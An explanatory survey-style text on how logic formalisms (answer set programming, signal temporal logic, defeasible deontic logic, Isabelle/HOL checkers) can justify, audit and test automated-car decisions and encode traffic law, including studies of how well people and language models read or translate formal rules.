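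People often want to know why a car did one thing rather than another. To answer "Why not keep going?", the program needs a rule for when the car may keep going, such as when there is no unsafe gap. That rule applies if the lane ahead is empty or the gap is at least 56.3 m, and neither was true. This answer contains more than the trace does, because it covers every way the car could have been allowed to keep going.

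Another useful question is what would have had to be different. Changing one value at a time gives these turning points:

| Quantity | Value used | Decision reverses at about | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 50 m | 56.3 m | +13% |
| Automated car's speed | 30 m/s | 28.9 m/s | −4% |
| Speed of the car ahead | 25 m/s | 26.9 m/s | +8% |
| Response time | 0.5 s | 0.35 s | −30% |
| Automated car's braking | 6 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² | +8% |
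| Braking of the car ahead | 8 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² | −14% |

The smallest change in percentage terms is to the automated car's own speed. If it had been driving about 4 km/h slower, it would not have had to brake. But metres and metres per second have no common scale, so someone has to choose how to compare them. A passenger would probably find the speed most helpful. An auditor should closely examine the last three rows and the assumed acceleration, because those values are the manufacturer's assumptions rather than measurements. If the engineers had assumed that cars ahead never brake harder than 6.9 m/s², the car would not have braked in the same traffic.

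### Answer set programming and justification trees

Answer set programming (ASP) is a way of writing a problem as facts and rules and letting a solver work out what follows. The braking rule takes three lines, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
unsafe_gap(T) :- ahead(C,T), gap(C,G,T), safe_distance(C,D,T), G < D.
action(brake,T) :- unsafe_gap(T).
action(keep_going,T) :- not unsafe_gap(T).
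```

In this program, "not" means "cannot be proved", so "not unsafe_gap" is true unless the program can prove that the gap is unsafe. An answer set is a consistent collection of statements that satisfies all the rules.

Many ASP solvers replace every variable with all its possible values and then search for complete answer sets, which makes the reasoning hard to reconstruct. The s(CASP) system starts from a question and works backwards through only the rules it needs. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn this search into a justification tree, a proof trace in which each conclusion branches into the reasons for it. Templates translate the tree into English, with phrases such as "there is no evidence that".

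To justify a negative statement, s(CASP) creates an opposite for every rule. The opposite of the first line above is that there is no unsafe gap if no car is ahead, or if one is ahead and the gap is at least the safe distance. An engineer who wants to know why the car did not keep going can ask s(CASP) to prove "not keep going" and get the same kind of tree as for a positive statement. xclingo, another tool that Arias and colleagues tested, does not justify negative statements. In their medical example, it did not fully explain why the program had rejected certain drugs.

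The system can also leave a value open. In one of the paper's examples, Bob stays at home on Mondays, and a query about when he goes to the opera returns "any day except Monday". With the gap left open, the braking program could similarly return "smaller than 56.3 m", where 56.3 m is the first turning point in the table.

Producing the trees takes little time compared with the reasoning itself. Arias and colleagues used a program that recommends treatment for heart failure. It ran in 340 milliseconds without a justification and took at most 15% longer with one. xclingo needed almost two minutes because it worked through all 1,024 of the program's answer sets. A driving program would have different rules and much less time, so the relative increase is more informative here than the absolute times.

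A justification tree may give only one of several sufficient reasons for a decision. At the pedestrian crossing, a woman stepped off the kerb just as the van in front braked, so two rules might each have required the car to stop. A tree that mentions only the woman would be correct but incomplete. s(CASP) can produce a separate tree for the van, but someone has to ask for it. The user can also choose how much detail to display, and a short version hides some of the steps.

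### Choosing driving actions with 35 rules

*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) uses s(CASP) to choose driving actions. Neural networks are meant to supply the facts, such as the lanes, the objects and their predicted paths. The navigation system supplies a short-term aim, such as merging left. The program then applies 35 rules for actions such as braking, accelerating, turning and changing lane. One rule, similar to the rule above, is to brake if there is an object ahead in the same lane within stopping distance.

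Each action has default rules that give reasons for it and exceptions that can rule it out. In the paper's example, the car waits to merge into busy traffic and changes lane once there is room. In plain words, the tree for the lane change reads: the car changes lane because it intends to merge left and there is no evidence against doing so; there is no evidence against it because the left lane is clear; and the lane is clear because there is no evidence of anything blocking it.

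The last step deserves the most attention because it shows only that the list of facts contained no obstacle, not that a sensor checked the lane and found it empty. The tree could have been exactly the same if the perception system had missed a motorcyclist. Anyone reading such a tree should therefore ask, at each "no evidence" line, what the car was able to detect.

Kothawade and colleagues measured computing time on scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recordings made from a car. They had labelled the scenes by hand, so the figures do not include the time a neural network would need to label them. On a laptop processor, a decision took 106 ms on average on a campus and 413 ms in a city. The slowest took 873 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 26 m.

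Computing time also affects the braking rule because it is part of the response time. Increasing the response time from 0.5 s to 0.873 s increases the safe distance from 56.3 m to 71.9 m. A faster computer would help, but the manufacturer would have to base the response time on the slowest expected decision, not the average. Connecting AUTO-DISCERN to a driving simulator and a real car was still future work.

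### Signal temporal logic: by how much, and for how long?

The three-line program judges a single moment. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a time limit. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies it to measured quantities that change over time, such as a gap in metres. An engineer could use it to write two separate requirements:

- Always, the gap is at least the safe distance.
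- Always, if the gap is smaller than the safe distance, the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more within 0.5 s.

STL can give each requirement a number called its robustness. The number is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much. For the first requirement at the moment in question, the robustness is the gap minus the safe distance, or 50 − 56.3 = −6.3 m. When a requirement must "always" hold, its robustness is the lowest value over the whole period, so values of +3 m, −6.3 m and −2 m give −6.3 m.

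The second requirement can have a different result. "If the gap is too small, brake" means the same as "either the gap is large enough or the car brakes", and for "either … or" STL takes the higher of the two values. Suppose the car reaches 6.4 m/s² within half a second. Its braking exceeds the required value by 0.4, which is higher than −6.3, so the car has met the requirement. (The two numbers are in different units, so engineers would normally put them on a common scale first.)

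If an auditor finds that the automated car broke the first requirement, that doesn't prove the car did anything wrong, because another driver can cut in and make the gap unsafe in an instant. To judge how the car responded, the auditor has to check the second requirement.

Robustness also shows whether a measurement error could have changed the decision. The gap was 6.3 m too short, so a radar error of up to a metre could not have changed the decision to brake. If the gap had been only 0.3 m too short, the same error could have changed it. A proof trace that records only "yes" at each step would not distinguish these cases. However, a robustness value of −6.3 m does not explain how the shortfall arose, so an engineer still needs the speeds and the formula.

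### Defeasible deontic logic: when may an exception win?

Deontic logic deals with what someone ought to do, may do or must not do. In its defeasible form, a conclusion holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. Here is the braking rule with an exception invented for this example:

- R1: if the gap is unsafe, the car ought to brake.
- R2: if the gap is unsafe, a lorry is close behind and the next lane is free, the car may change lane instead of braking.
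- R2 is stronger than R1.

To conclude that the car ought to brake, the program must find a rule that supports braking and whose conditions are true. For every opposing rule, it must then either show that the rule's conditions are false or find a stronger rule that overrides it. If there is no lorry, R2 does not apply and the car ought to brake. If there is a lorry and the next lane is free, the trace shows that R1 applied but R2 overrode it. Without that record, an investigator who knew only R1 might conclude that the car had broken its own rules.

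If the engineers forget the third line, the two rules block each other and the program derives no duty to brake. That could be dangerous, but engineers can easily find the mistake before the car goes on sale by searching for conflicting rules with no order of priority. AUTO-DISCERN also has exceptions, but its programmers write them into the rules for each action. A separate list of priorities is easier for a lawyer or an approval authority to review.

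This kind of logic also separates what the car should have done from what it did. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) makes a similar separation using Prolog, an older logic programming language. The paper expresses some of the UK Highway Code's junction rules in a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog. In its simulation, cars check the rules before they enter a junction, and separate programs log possible violations. Other programs later use the log and the car's own reasoning to determine whether an exception excuses the car. The simulation has only three roads and two junctions, and assumes that all sensor readings are correct.

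The three formalisms add different things to the same rule:

| Formalism | Result for a gap of 50 m | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer set programming | Brake, with the facts and rules that led there | Reasons for rejecting the alternatives |
| Signal temporal logic | −6.3 m | The size of the shortfall and how it changes over time |
| Defeasible deontic logic | The car ought to brake, unless a stronger rule applies | Priorities between rules, and a distinction between duty and action |

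A manufacturer could combine them, for instance by choosing the action with an answer set program and checking the recordings with signal temporal logic.

### When the car ahead disappears from view

All three versions start from the fact that a car is 50 m ahead. On a busy road, a van might pull across and hide that car for a few seconds. If the program lost the fact while the car was hidden, it would find no unsafe gap to a car that was still there.

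*Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019) uses answer set programming to track objects in video and explain why one goes missing. A neural network detects objects in each frame, and a standard filter predicts where the objects from earlier frames should be now. The program matches detections to predictions. If an expected object is missing, the program has to find a reason: the object left the field of view, it is hidden behind something, or the detector missed it. This is abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The program keeps the combination of matches and reasons that scores best.

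In one scene, a car disappears behind another car that is turning left. The program concludes at frame 179 that the first car is hidden, and uses that car's earlier movement to predict where and when it will reappear (frame 202). Another rule produces a warning if a hidden road user may soon come out in front of the automated car. A planner could use this warning to slow the automated car down.

Suchan and colleagues tested the method on KITTI. Reasoning about hidden objects raised tracking accuracy from 45.72% to 50.5% for cars and from 28.71% to 32.57% for pedestrians. The program confused one car with another 165 times, compared with 1,097 times without the reasoning. But false detections of cars rose from 785 to 1,311, perhaps because the program sometimes kept tracking cars that were no longer there. Accuracy was low partly because the tracking method was deliberately simple. The figures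 measure how well the program followed objects, not how often "hidden behind the van" was the right explanation.

The program was fast enough for these recordings, at 33.9 frames per second, but it slowed sharply in crowded scenes. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) reports artificial tests in which a frame took 23 ms with 5 tracked objects, 62 ms with 20, 512 ms with 50 and about 4 seconds with 100. With 50 objects, the reasoning alone would use up the half-second response time in the braking example.

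If the car is hidden, the fact in line 2 of the proof trace is a hypothesis based on where the sensors last detected the car. The later steps would look the same as for a measured car, and could lead to the same decision to brake. The trace should therefore mark the fact as inferred and give the time of the last detection, so that an investigator doesn't mistake it for an observation.

### A checker with a mathematical proof

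The RSS formula is short enough to check by hand, but somebody still has to show that it prevents collisions and that the software calculates it correctly. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, shows both for a closely related rule, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. The paper starts from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but doesn't specify that distance.

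Equations describe how two cars, one behind the other, brake and where each would stop. If the rear car would stop before the point where the front car began to brake, there is no collision. If it would stop level with or beyond the front car's final position, the cars collide. If it would stop between those two points, the cars may still collide while both are moving, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

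That last possibility is easy to overlook. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², with no delay. If they start 5 m apart, they touch after about 1.4 seconds, even though any gap above 4.2 m would be enough if only their stopping points mattered. The checker covers this case and requires a gap of more than 6.25 m.

Rizaldi and colleagues proved that their checker is sound and complete, meaning that it reports a distance as safe exactly when the equations allow no collision. Isabelle can also generate the program code automatically, and that code can calculate with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. An auditor can rerun the proof because its files are public in Isabelle's online archive, in a version dated February 2026 (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic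 Rules*).

Yet for the motorway example, this proven checker gives the opposite answer to the RSS rule. It calculates a safe distance of 35.9 m, so a gap of 50 m is safe. This calculation uses a reaction time of zero, on the grounds that an automated car can react almost instantly. If the car instead continues at a constant 30 m/s for half a second, it needs another 15 m, which brings the total to 50.9 m and makes a gap of 50 m just too small. RSS adds a further 5.3 m because it assumes that the car speeds up during that half-second. Both calculations are correct under their own assumptions, but a proof cannot show which assumptions suit a real car.

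Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, later allowed for reaction time and added German rules on overtaking. Their program is a monitor, which checks recorded behaviour against rules. It converts the positions and speeds from a car's recorder into statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the car has begun to overtake" or "the distance to the vehicles behind is safe". It then checks these statements against temporal formulas, one of which requires a safe distance to the vehicles behind whenever the car is moving out to overtake.

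Even "the car has begun to overtake" needs an exact definition. Rizaldi and colleagues define overtaking as starting when the car first touches the line between the lanes and ending when it is completely back in its original lane. They proved that the code for detecting the move into the other lane finds the right moments. An investigator can therefore use the monitor to find out which rule a car broke and when, but not why the planner made the car pull out, because the monitor works from the car's movements and not from the planner's reasoning.

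### From the trace back to the law, and forward to a test

A proof trace may cite Rule 1 and its settings without explaining why the response time is 0.5 s. That reason belongs in the design documents. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) proposes a way to record it. An ontology is a formal description of the things in a field and how they relate. The paper's ontology links each manoeuvre that engineers specify for a situation to its sources, such as the traffic code, and to the assumptions behind it.

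Salem and colleagues' main example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in Germany. The engineers may assume that an adult who is not on the marked area will wait for the car to pass, but a child might believe that they have right of way there too and step out. If the assumption is written down, a reviewer can ask what happens when it is false. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios and found that writing assumptions down helped to find and deal with gaps in the specification.

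This document is meant for the design stage, so it isn't used to make decisions while the car is driving. It would complement a proof trace well. An auditor could follow the trace from "brake" back to Rule 1, then use the document to find the traffic law behind the rule and the engineers' reason for assuming that other cars brake at no more than 8 m/s².

Logic can also produce tests for the rule. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a short description of a traffic situation into a simulation. The description might specify that one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another and ends up ahead of it in the same lane. An answer set program finds a rough plan on a grid of cells one metre long and one lane wide. A motion planner turns the plan into paths that real cars could drive, and a monitor rejects any simulation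 that doesn't match the description.

Bartocci and colleagues ran ten simulations for each of seven descriptions, and all 70 matched the descriptions. Most took minutes. But the ten versions of a situation were often very similar, because the solver tended to change only the last steps of a plan. When they varied the starting conditions at random, with 50 attempts per description, they got more variety, but some simulations failed to match and others ran out of time.

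To test the braking rule, engineers could request many situations with gaps between 40 and 70 m and check whether the car always brakes when it should. The monitor would check only that the simulation contained the requested traffic, so engineers would need a second check, perhaps the STL requirement above, to judge how the car behaved.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can first check that each step follows from the ones before it. A pocket calculator is enough for the braking decision, but a longer trace needs a small program that applies each cited rule to the cited facts. This program can be much simpler than the planner because it only has to confirm a decision the planner has already found. It can also come from a different company than the planner, so the two are less likely to contain the same mistake.

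The auditor can also check that the car used the approved rules. The manufacturer can compute a digital fingerprint of the rule file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and give it to the approval authority. If the car stores the fingerprint of the rules it used with each trace, the auditor can compare it with the approved one. This check is worthwhile because changing one setting from 8 to 6.9 would reverse the braking decision without making any step of the trace look odd.

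Finally, the auditor can replay the decision by feeding the recorded values into the same software. For this one rule, the record needs only two speeds, a gap and the version of the rule file. However, the EU recorder doesn't have to store the speeds or the gap.

Replaying some decisions requires the complete list of facts the program had, not just the ones in the trace, because a decision such as "keep going" depends on the absence of an unsafe gap. The software must also behave the same way in the replay. If a problem has several answer sets, a solver might return a different one on another run. A solver that stops when its time runs out might also reach a different result on a slower computer. Engineers can prevent both, for example by fixing the search order and limiting the number of steps instead of the time, but they have to do so before the car goes on sale.

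### What remains outside the proof

A valid trace can start from a false fact, such as a radar reading of 50 m when the gap is 60 m. Rules can catch some of these errors. Kothawade and colleagues describe a rule that compares a speed limit sign with what is reasonable for the area, so that a car which misreads 35 as 85 in a city doesn't act on the misreading. But such a rule catches only errors that produce an implausible value, and a gap of 50 m is plausible.

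The rules can be wrong too. Suppose the car keeps going because the gap is 60 m, but the car ahead then brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. The safe distance for that braking would have been 64.1 m. In the bad case that RSS assumes, the cars would collide even though the planner had followed its approved rule exactly. The trace would show investigators which setting to question, but it could not have warned anyone beforehand that the setting was too low. Whether engineers can express all of traffic law in rules like these is a separate question.

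An auditor must also establish that the logic chose the action. Saz, Xu and Fekri (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication*, wrote 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook in formal logic. In their system, cars send selected observations to a roadside computer, which infers hazards and right of way and sends its conclusions back. A language model in each car then picks the action based on these conclusions and a description of the scene. The cars completed all ten simulated scenarios without a collision. An auditor could check the proof that a car ought to stop, but the proof would not show why the language model decided to stop or whether it would do so again.

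## Can traffic law be written in logic, and can people check the result?

Researchers have written many traffic rules in logic, mostly for motorways, overtaking and junctions. They had to choose numbers and definitions that the law leaves open, and different teams made different choices. A program can then check a recorded drive against these rules the same way every time. But someone also has to check that the rules match the law, and experiments suggest that people are poor at this kind of checking, even when the logic is translated into English.

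### One sentence of German law

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations, the StVO, requires drivers to keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, so that they can stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. A judge can apply this rule as written, but before a program can apply it, someone has to specify how hard each vehicle can brake, how quickly the rear one reacts, and whether a driver breaks the rule the moment another car cuts in.

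In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translate traffic rules into logic in four steps. They collect the statute, court decisions and legal commentary, restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, define the predicates it needs, and combine those into a temporal logic formula. Lawyers can criticise the restatement without reading any logic. The restated safe-distance rule gives a driver time to restore the gap after another car cuts in. The researchers set this time at three seconds. They also assume that the reaction time is 0.3 s, that the automated car brakes at 10 m/s², and that the car ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s².

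Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, encode the same sentence with a reaction time of one second and no allowance for cutting in. Take again the automated car travelling at 30 m/s behind a car travelling at 25 m/s. The required gap depends heavily on the settings:

| Settings | Smallest permitted gap |
|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues: reaction 0.3 s, braking 10 and 10.5 m/s² | 24.2 m |
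| The same braking, with the one-second reaction time of Esterle and colleagues | 45.2 m |
| The RSS rule from the motorway example: response 0.5 s, braking 6 and 8 m/s² | 56.3 m |
| The braking from the motorway example, with a one-second reaction time and no acceleration | 65.9 m |

A car 40 m behind obeys the law under the first settings and breaks it under the second, although the recording is the same, neither program contains a mistake, and both sets of settings are defensible. A computer may well react in 0.3 s, but a car can't brake at 10 m/s² on a wet road. Esterle and colleagues note that the maximum braking is not clearly defined and may change with the road surface.

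The two teams also disagree about passing on the right. German law generally forbids this but allows it in dense traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues allow it if the vehicle on the left has at least three others ahead of it in its lane, all moving at 60 km/h or less, and the passing car is less than 20 km/h faster. Esterle and colleagues count traffic as dense when a car has eight or more others within 20 m. If a long line of cars is moving at 50 km/h on a motorway, spaced 25 m apart, an automated car may pass them on the right at 60 km/h under the first encoding but not under the second.

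Courts have made a few of these choices. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a court set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues use that figure for cars too, because they found no other. Another ruling established that merely passing a vehicle counts as overtaking, whereas Rizaldi and colleagues require the car to change lanes, pass and return. If a car passes a lorry and stays in the left lane, it has therefore overtaken under the court's definition but not under Rizaldi and colleagues', and the speed rule applies only under the court's.

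Engineers chose most of the rest. Maierhofer and colleagues consulted lawyers, while Esterle and colleagues left legal experts' review to future work. No lawmaker chose the 0.3 seconds or the eight vehicles. An authority that approves a car using such figures accepts an interpretation of the law along with the software, so it ought to know what the figures are.

### What researchers have covered

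The motorway paper contains nine rules, including rules on speed, distance, needless braking, stopping, reversing and keeping a lane free for emergency vehicles. Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of them on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly on German motorways. They found that 62.9% of the vehicles always kept a safe distance, 77.9% kept to the speed limits and 36.6% obeyed all eight rules.

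A low score can mean that people drive badly or that the encoding is too strict. For distance, bad driving is the more likely explanation, because a required gap of 24 m at 108 km/h is not strict. The 100% score on the rule against reversing and U-turns shows only that the program raised no false alarms, because no vehicle did either in the recordings.

Esterle and colleagues measured violations by time rather than by vehicle. Drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time in a German merging scene, compared with 4% in a Chinese one. About one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. They found many more violations of the distance rule than Rizaldi and colleagues had, which they attribute to including a reaction time. They also used the recordings to find errors in their own predicates, which is a good reason to test any encoding on real traffic before relying on it.

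Junctions are harder. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) covers stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. At two German junctions, about 90% of recorded vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, so compliance was lower among those that did. Drivers mainly broke the rule by rolling slowly over the line. But the encoding also requires the car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line, so a driver who stopped for two seconds would fail as well.

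The law also forbids drivers from endangering others at a junction, which Maierhofer and colleagues translate into measurable limits. The car must not make a vehicle within 15 m brake at 1 m/s² or more, and must not be in the area where their paths cross if the other vehicle will arrive within a second. After the other vehicle leaves, the car must wait half a second before entering. These figures are reasonable, but another team could easily choose a gap of two seconds.

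The paper leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, pedestrian crossings, buses and police signals, and assumes that the car has a clear view. Its rules would therefore not help to judge the car that braked for the woman at the crossing, or the Waymo car that lost sight of the officer directing traffic.

In Australia, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) worked on Queensland's overtaking rules, which contain phrases such as "clear view" and "safely overtake". They argue that an automated car can hardly follow such phrases without further interpretation. The team wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2023). They chose overtaking because it is one of the hardest parts of the traffic rules, with many varied conditions. They evaluated the result on simulated overtaking manoeuvres (*Advising Autonomous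 Cars about the Rules of the Road*, 2022).

Some of the several hundred rules in the UK Highway Code concern a driver's thoughts. One tells drivers not to assume that they can simply follow a vehicle ahead that is overtaking. A monitor can measure how closely a car follows, but it can't observe an assumption. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) warns that turning such advice into something an outsider can measure may change the logic of the rule.

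Sartor and colleagues encoded rules 170 to 183, on junctions, and also had to deal with two kinds of rule. Those with "MUST" refer to legal duties, and breaking them is an offence. Most of the others describe how a good driver behaves, with phrases such as "take extra care". Rule 171 contains both kinds. A driver must stop behind the line at a stop sign, which is easy to encode, and should then wait for "a safe gap in the traffic", which raises the same problems as "a sufficient distance".

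Together, these projects cover a good part of motorway driving, some overtaking, and junctions without pedestrians. A robotaxi in a city centre would need much more.

### Exceptions, conflicts and rulebooks

Suppose a van has broken down in a narrow street with a solid white line down the middle. An automated car behind it can pass only by crossing the line. Most human drivers would wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and go round.

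*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid line. One rule forbids overtaking by using the oncoming lane. Its logical form covers only that way of overtaking, so a car may still overtake a motorcycle without leaving its own lane. The formula also applies only if the other vehicle is "driving on" the lane, so it would not stop a car from passing a broken-down van, but a general ban on crossing the line still would.

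Engineers can handle an exception to a traffic rule in several ways. They can write it into the rule's conditions, as Esterle and colleagues do for passing on the right, but each exception makes the conditions longer. They can add a separate rule that overrides the first, as in defeasible deontic logic. Or they can let the vehicle break the rule and judge its excuse later, as Sartor and colleagues do when an ambulance crosses a red light in their simulation.

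A rulebook, in this field, is a set of rules with an order of priority. It lets a planner decide which rule to break when it can't obey them all. A simple one for the blocked street might be:

1. Do not hit anyone.
2. Do not cross a solid line.
3. Do not delay the journey.

The planner measures how badly each possible manoeuvre breaks each rule. It compares the manoeuvres on rule 1, uses rule 2 only to break ties, and uses rule 3 only if they are still tied. If the road is clear, waiting and passing are equally good on rule 1, but waiting is better on rule 2, so the car waits. It will wait indefinitely, because in a strict ranking no delay outweighs even one metre across the line.

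Swapping rules 2 and 3 gets the car moving, but the car would then also cross the line to save a few seconds behind a slow cyclist. A better solution is to add a new rule above the one about the line: do not remain behind a stationary obstacle for more than 60 seconds. The car would then wait for a minute and pass when it was safe. An engineer again chooses both the 60 seconds and the ranking, but an assessor can read them on a single page and object to them. That is much harder if the same preferences are spread over the weights of a neural network.

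Sometimes the law itself contains the conflict. Where a lane ends, the StVO requires drivers in the continuing lane to let others in one at a time (the zip rule). On a motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way over traffic joining it. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO does not make the first rule an exception to the second. A driver who wants to merge may not force their way in, and after a collision the two drivers often share the blame. The researchers encoded the zip rule but left right of way for later, so their rules don't conflict. An engineer who encodes both has to decide which takes priority, which the legislature has not done.

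### How well do people read formal rules?

Supporters of formal logic often argue that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this claim in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plan could meet it and still lose.

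After some practice, each participant judged 30 cases. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. On average, participants answered correctly 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing at random among the three answers.

Participants preferred English to the other formats but were not significantly more accurate with it, which suggests that the symbols were not the main difficulty. Familiarity with formal methods improved scores somewhat, but the participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

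Participants also erred in a dangerous direction, toward approving specifications. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they judged it wrongly more often than correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. An assessor who checked a braking rule this way would think of a case in which the car stops in time and miss one in which it doesn't.

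Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their grid game differs from a vehicle approval. The task was new to all participants, and mistakes cost them only a small bonus. A professional assessor would have more training, more time and a better idea of what usually goes wrong. But the specifications were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols. The formula for German traffic lights repeats a similar block of conditions for turning left, going straight and turning right, and it covers only one traffic rule.

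A small mistake in a formula can change what a traffic rule bans. The ban on passing on the right does not apply in built-up areas, except on motorways. In logic, this becomes the condition "not in a built-up area, or on a motorway", joined by "and" to the other conditions, such as traffic not being dense. Without brackets around this condition, "and" is usually applied before "or", so the ban would cover every motorway, even in a traffic jam.

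Siu and colleagues review earlier experiments in which participants did better, but on easier tasks. In one, students on a formal methods course read specifications in a language called Z. They interpreted the symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In another, students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic were good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas, which is what formalising a law requires. They did better than Siu's participants at deciding whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula.

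That last task resembles an accident investigator's task of determining whether one recorded drive broke a rule, which a computer can do anyway. The approval authority has the harder task of judging whether a rule is good enough for every drive the rule permits. A computer can help by searching for a permitted drive that ends in a collision, but it cannot determine whether the formula expresses what the legislature intended.

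Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

### Controlled English and language models

One proposed remedy is restricted English, such as the Logical English that Sartor and colleagues use. In their version, a vehicle potentially violates the rule on entering a junction if it has a red light and has not stopped. Anyone can read this, but taken literally it also covers a car that is still slowing down some distance from the light. In the simulation, each monitor watches only one section of road, which may prevent false alarms, but the rule as written doesn't include that limit. Such a gap is easy to overlook when the wording is familiar, because readers supply the missing condition themselves.

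Another remedy is to have a language model translate the rules. Language models are now the most common way to turn English into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). For traffic rules, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that a system called TR2MTL reached 72.91% accuracy with GPT-4. The traffic rules came from sources such as the StVO and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

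Zin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate their 20 rules on solid lines into Prolog, and compared three methods:

| Method | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a prompt that guides the model through four steps | 15 of 20 |
| Original wording, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 |
| Near-Logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 |

In the four-step method, the model identifies who may or may not do what, describes the scene implied by the rule, maps this to predicates and writes the program. The second step seems especially useful, because a rule about a solid line rarely mentions the two lanes with traffic in opposite directions. Controlled English gave the lowest score, even though someone had already removed much of the ambiguity. But the test used only 20 rules, and the last two methods differ by one rule.

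The best models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 and would probably make fewer mistakes. But a translator that is right 95% of the time would still get 15 rules wrong in a code of 300. Someone would have to find those 15, and Siu's participants were worst at rejecting faulty specifications that look fine.

Some errors would not cause a visible failure. Zin and colleagues gave the model a list of 60 predicates but let it invent others, and left the handling of new ones to future work. Suppose the car's perception software reports that a vehicle is "driving on" a lane, but a translated rule applies only if the vehicle is "travelling on" the lane. Unless someone has defined the two terms as equivalent, the rule never applies, and the program could run for months without reporting a problem.

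*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches traffic laws, court cases and driving manuals for passages that fit the scene, instead of translating the law into logic. It then uses GPT-4o, a language model, to judge whether each possible action is legal and safe, and to cite the rules considered. Engineers can adapt a car to a new city more easily because they can add documents instead of writing formulas.

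But the judgement has no proof trace. The system is supposed to separate legal duties from advice. In one example, the proposed action is for a car with the right of way at a T-junction to continue at constant speed. The retrieved handbook passage tells drivers with the right of way to make sure that others are yielding. The system judged the action both unsafe and illegal, although the passage reads like advice. An assessor can see the passage and question the conclusion, but cannot check the step between them as they could in a logical proof.

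### What an authority can check, and what a passenger can use

An approval authority should not rely on its staff to approve formulas by reading them. It can ask the manufacturer for a plain-language restatement of each rule, the settings, the order of priority, and a list of the traffic rules that the encoding leaves out. Lawyers can judge all of these, while computers can search for contradictions and for predicates that no sensor supplies.

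Siu and colleagues recommend research into asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of asking them to approve one, and into showing examples of behaviour alongside the specification. Both changes would suit this work. For the distance rule, a computer could search for situations in which two encodings give different verdicts, such as the car that follows 40 m behind another. Assessors could watch the simulation and decide which verdict the law supports. This is closer to what a judge does, and it doesn't give assessors a single answer that they could approve without scrutiny.

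Passengers need something much shorter, and their interests may differ from those of people outside the car. Salem and colleagues note that passengers might want the car to stop for pedestrians only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians might expect it to slow down early. A passenger who finds the car overcautious may only want to know that somebody is about to cross.

Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, looked for a suitable commentary style by recording a driving instructor who talked through drives in London. In three hours of video with 87 stops and 60 lane changes, the instructor usually gave an observation, then a plan, and sometimes the road rule behind it. The instructor picked out the most relevant observations and sometimes explained what would have happened otherwise, such as getting stuck behind another vehicle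 after going round a bus.

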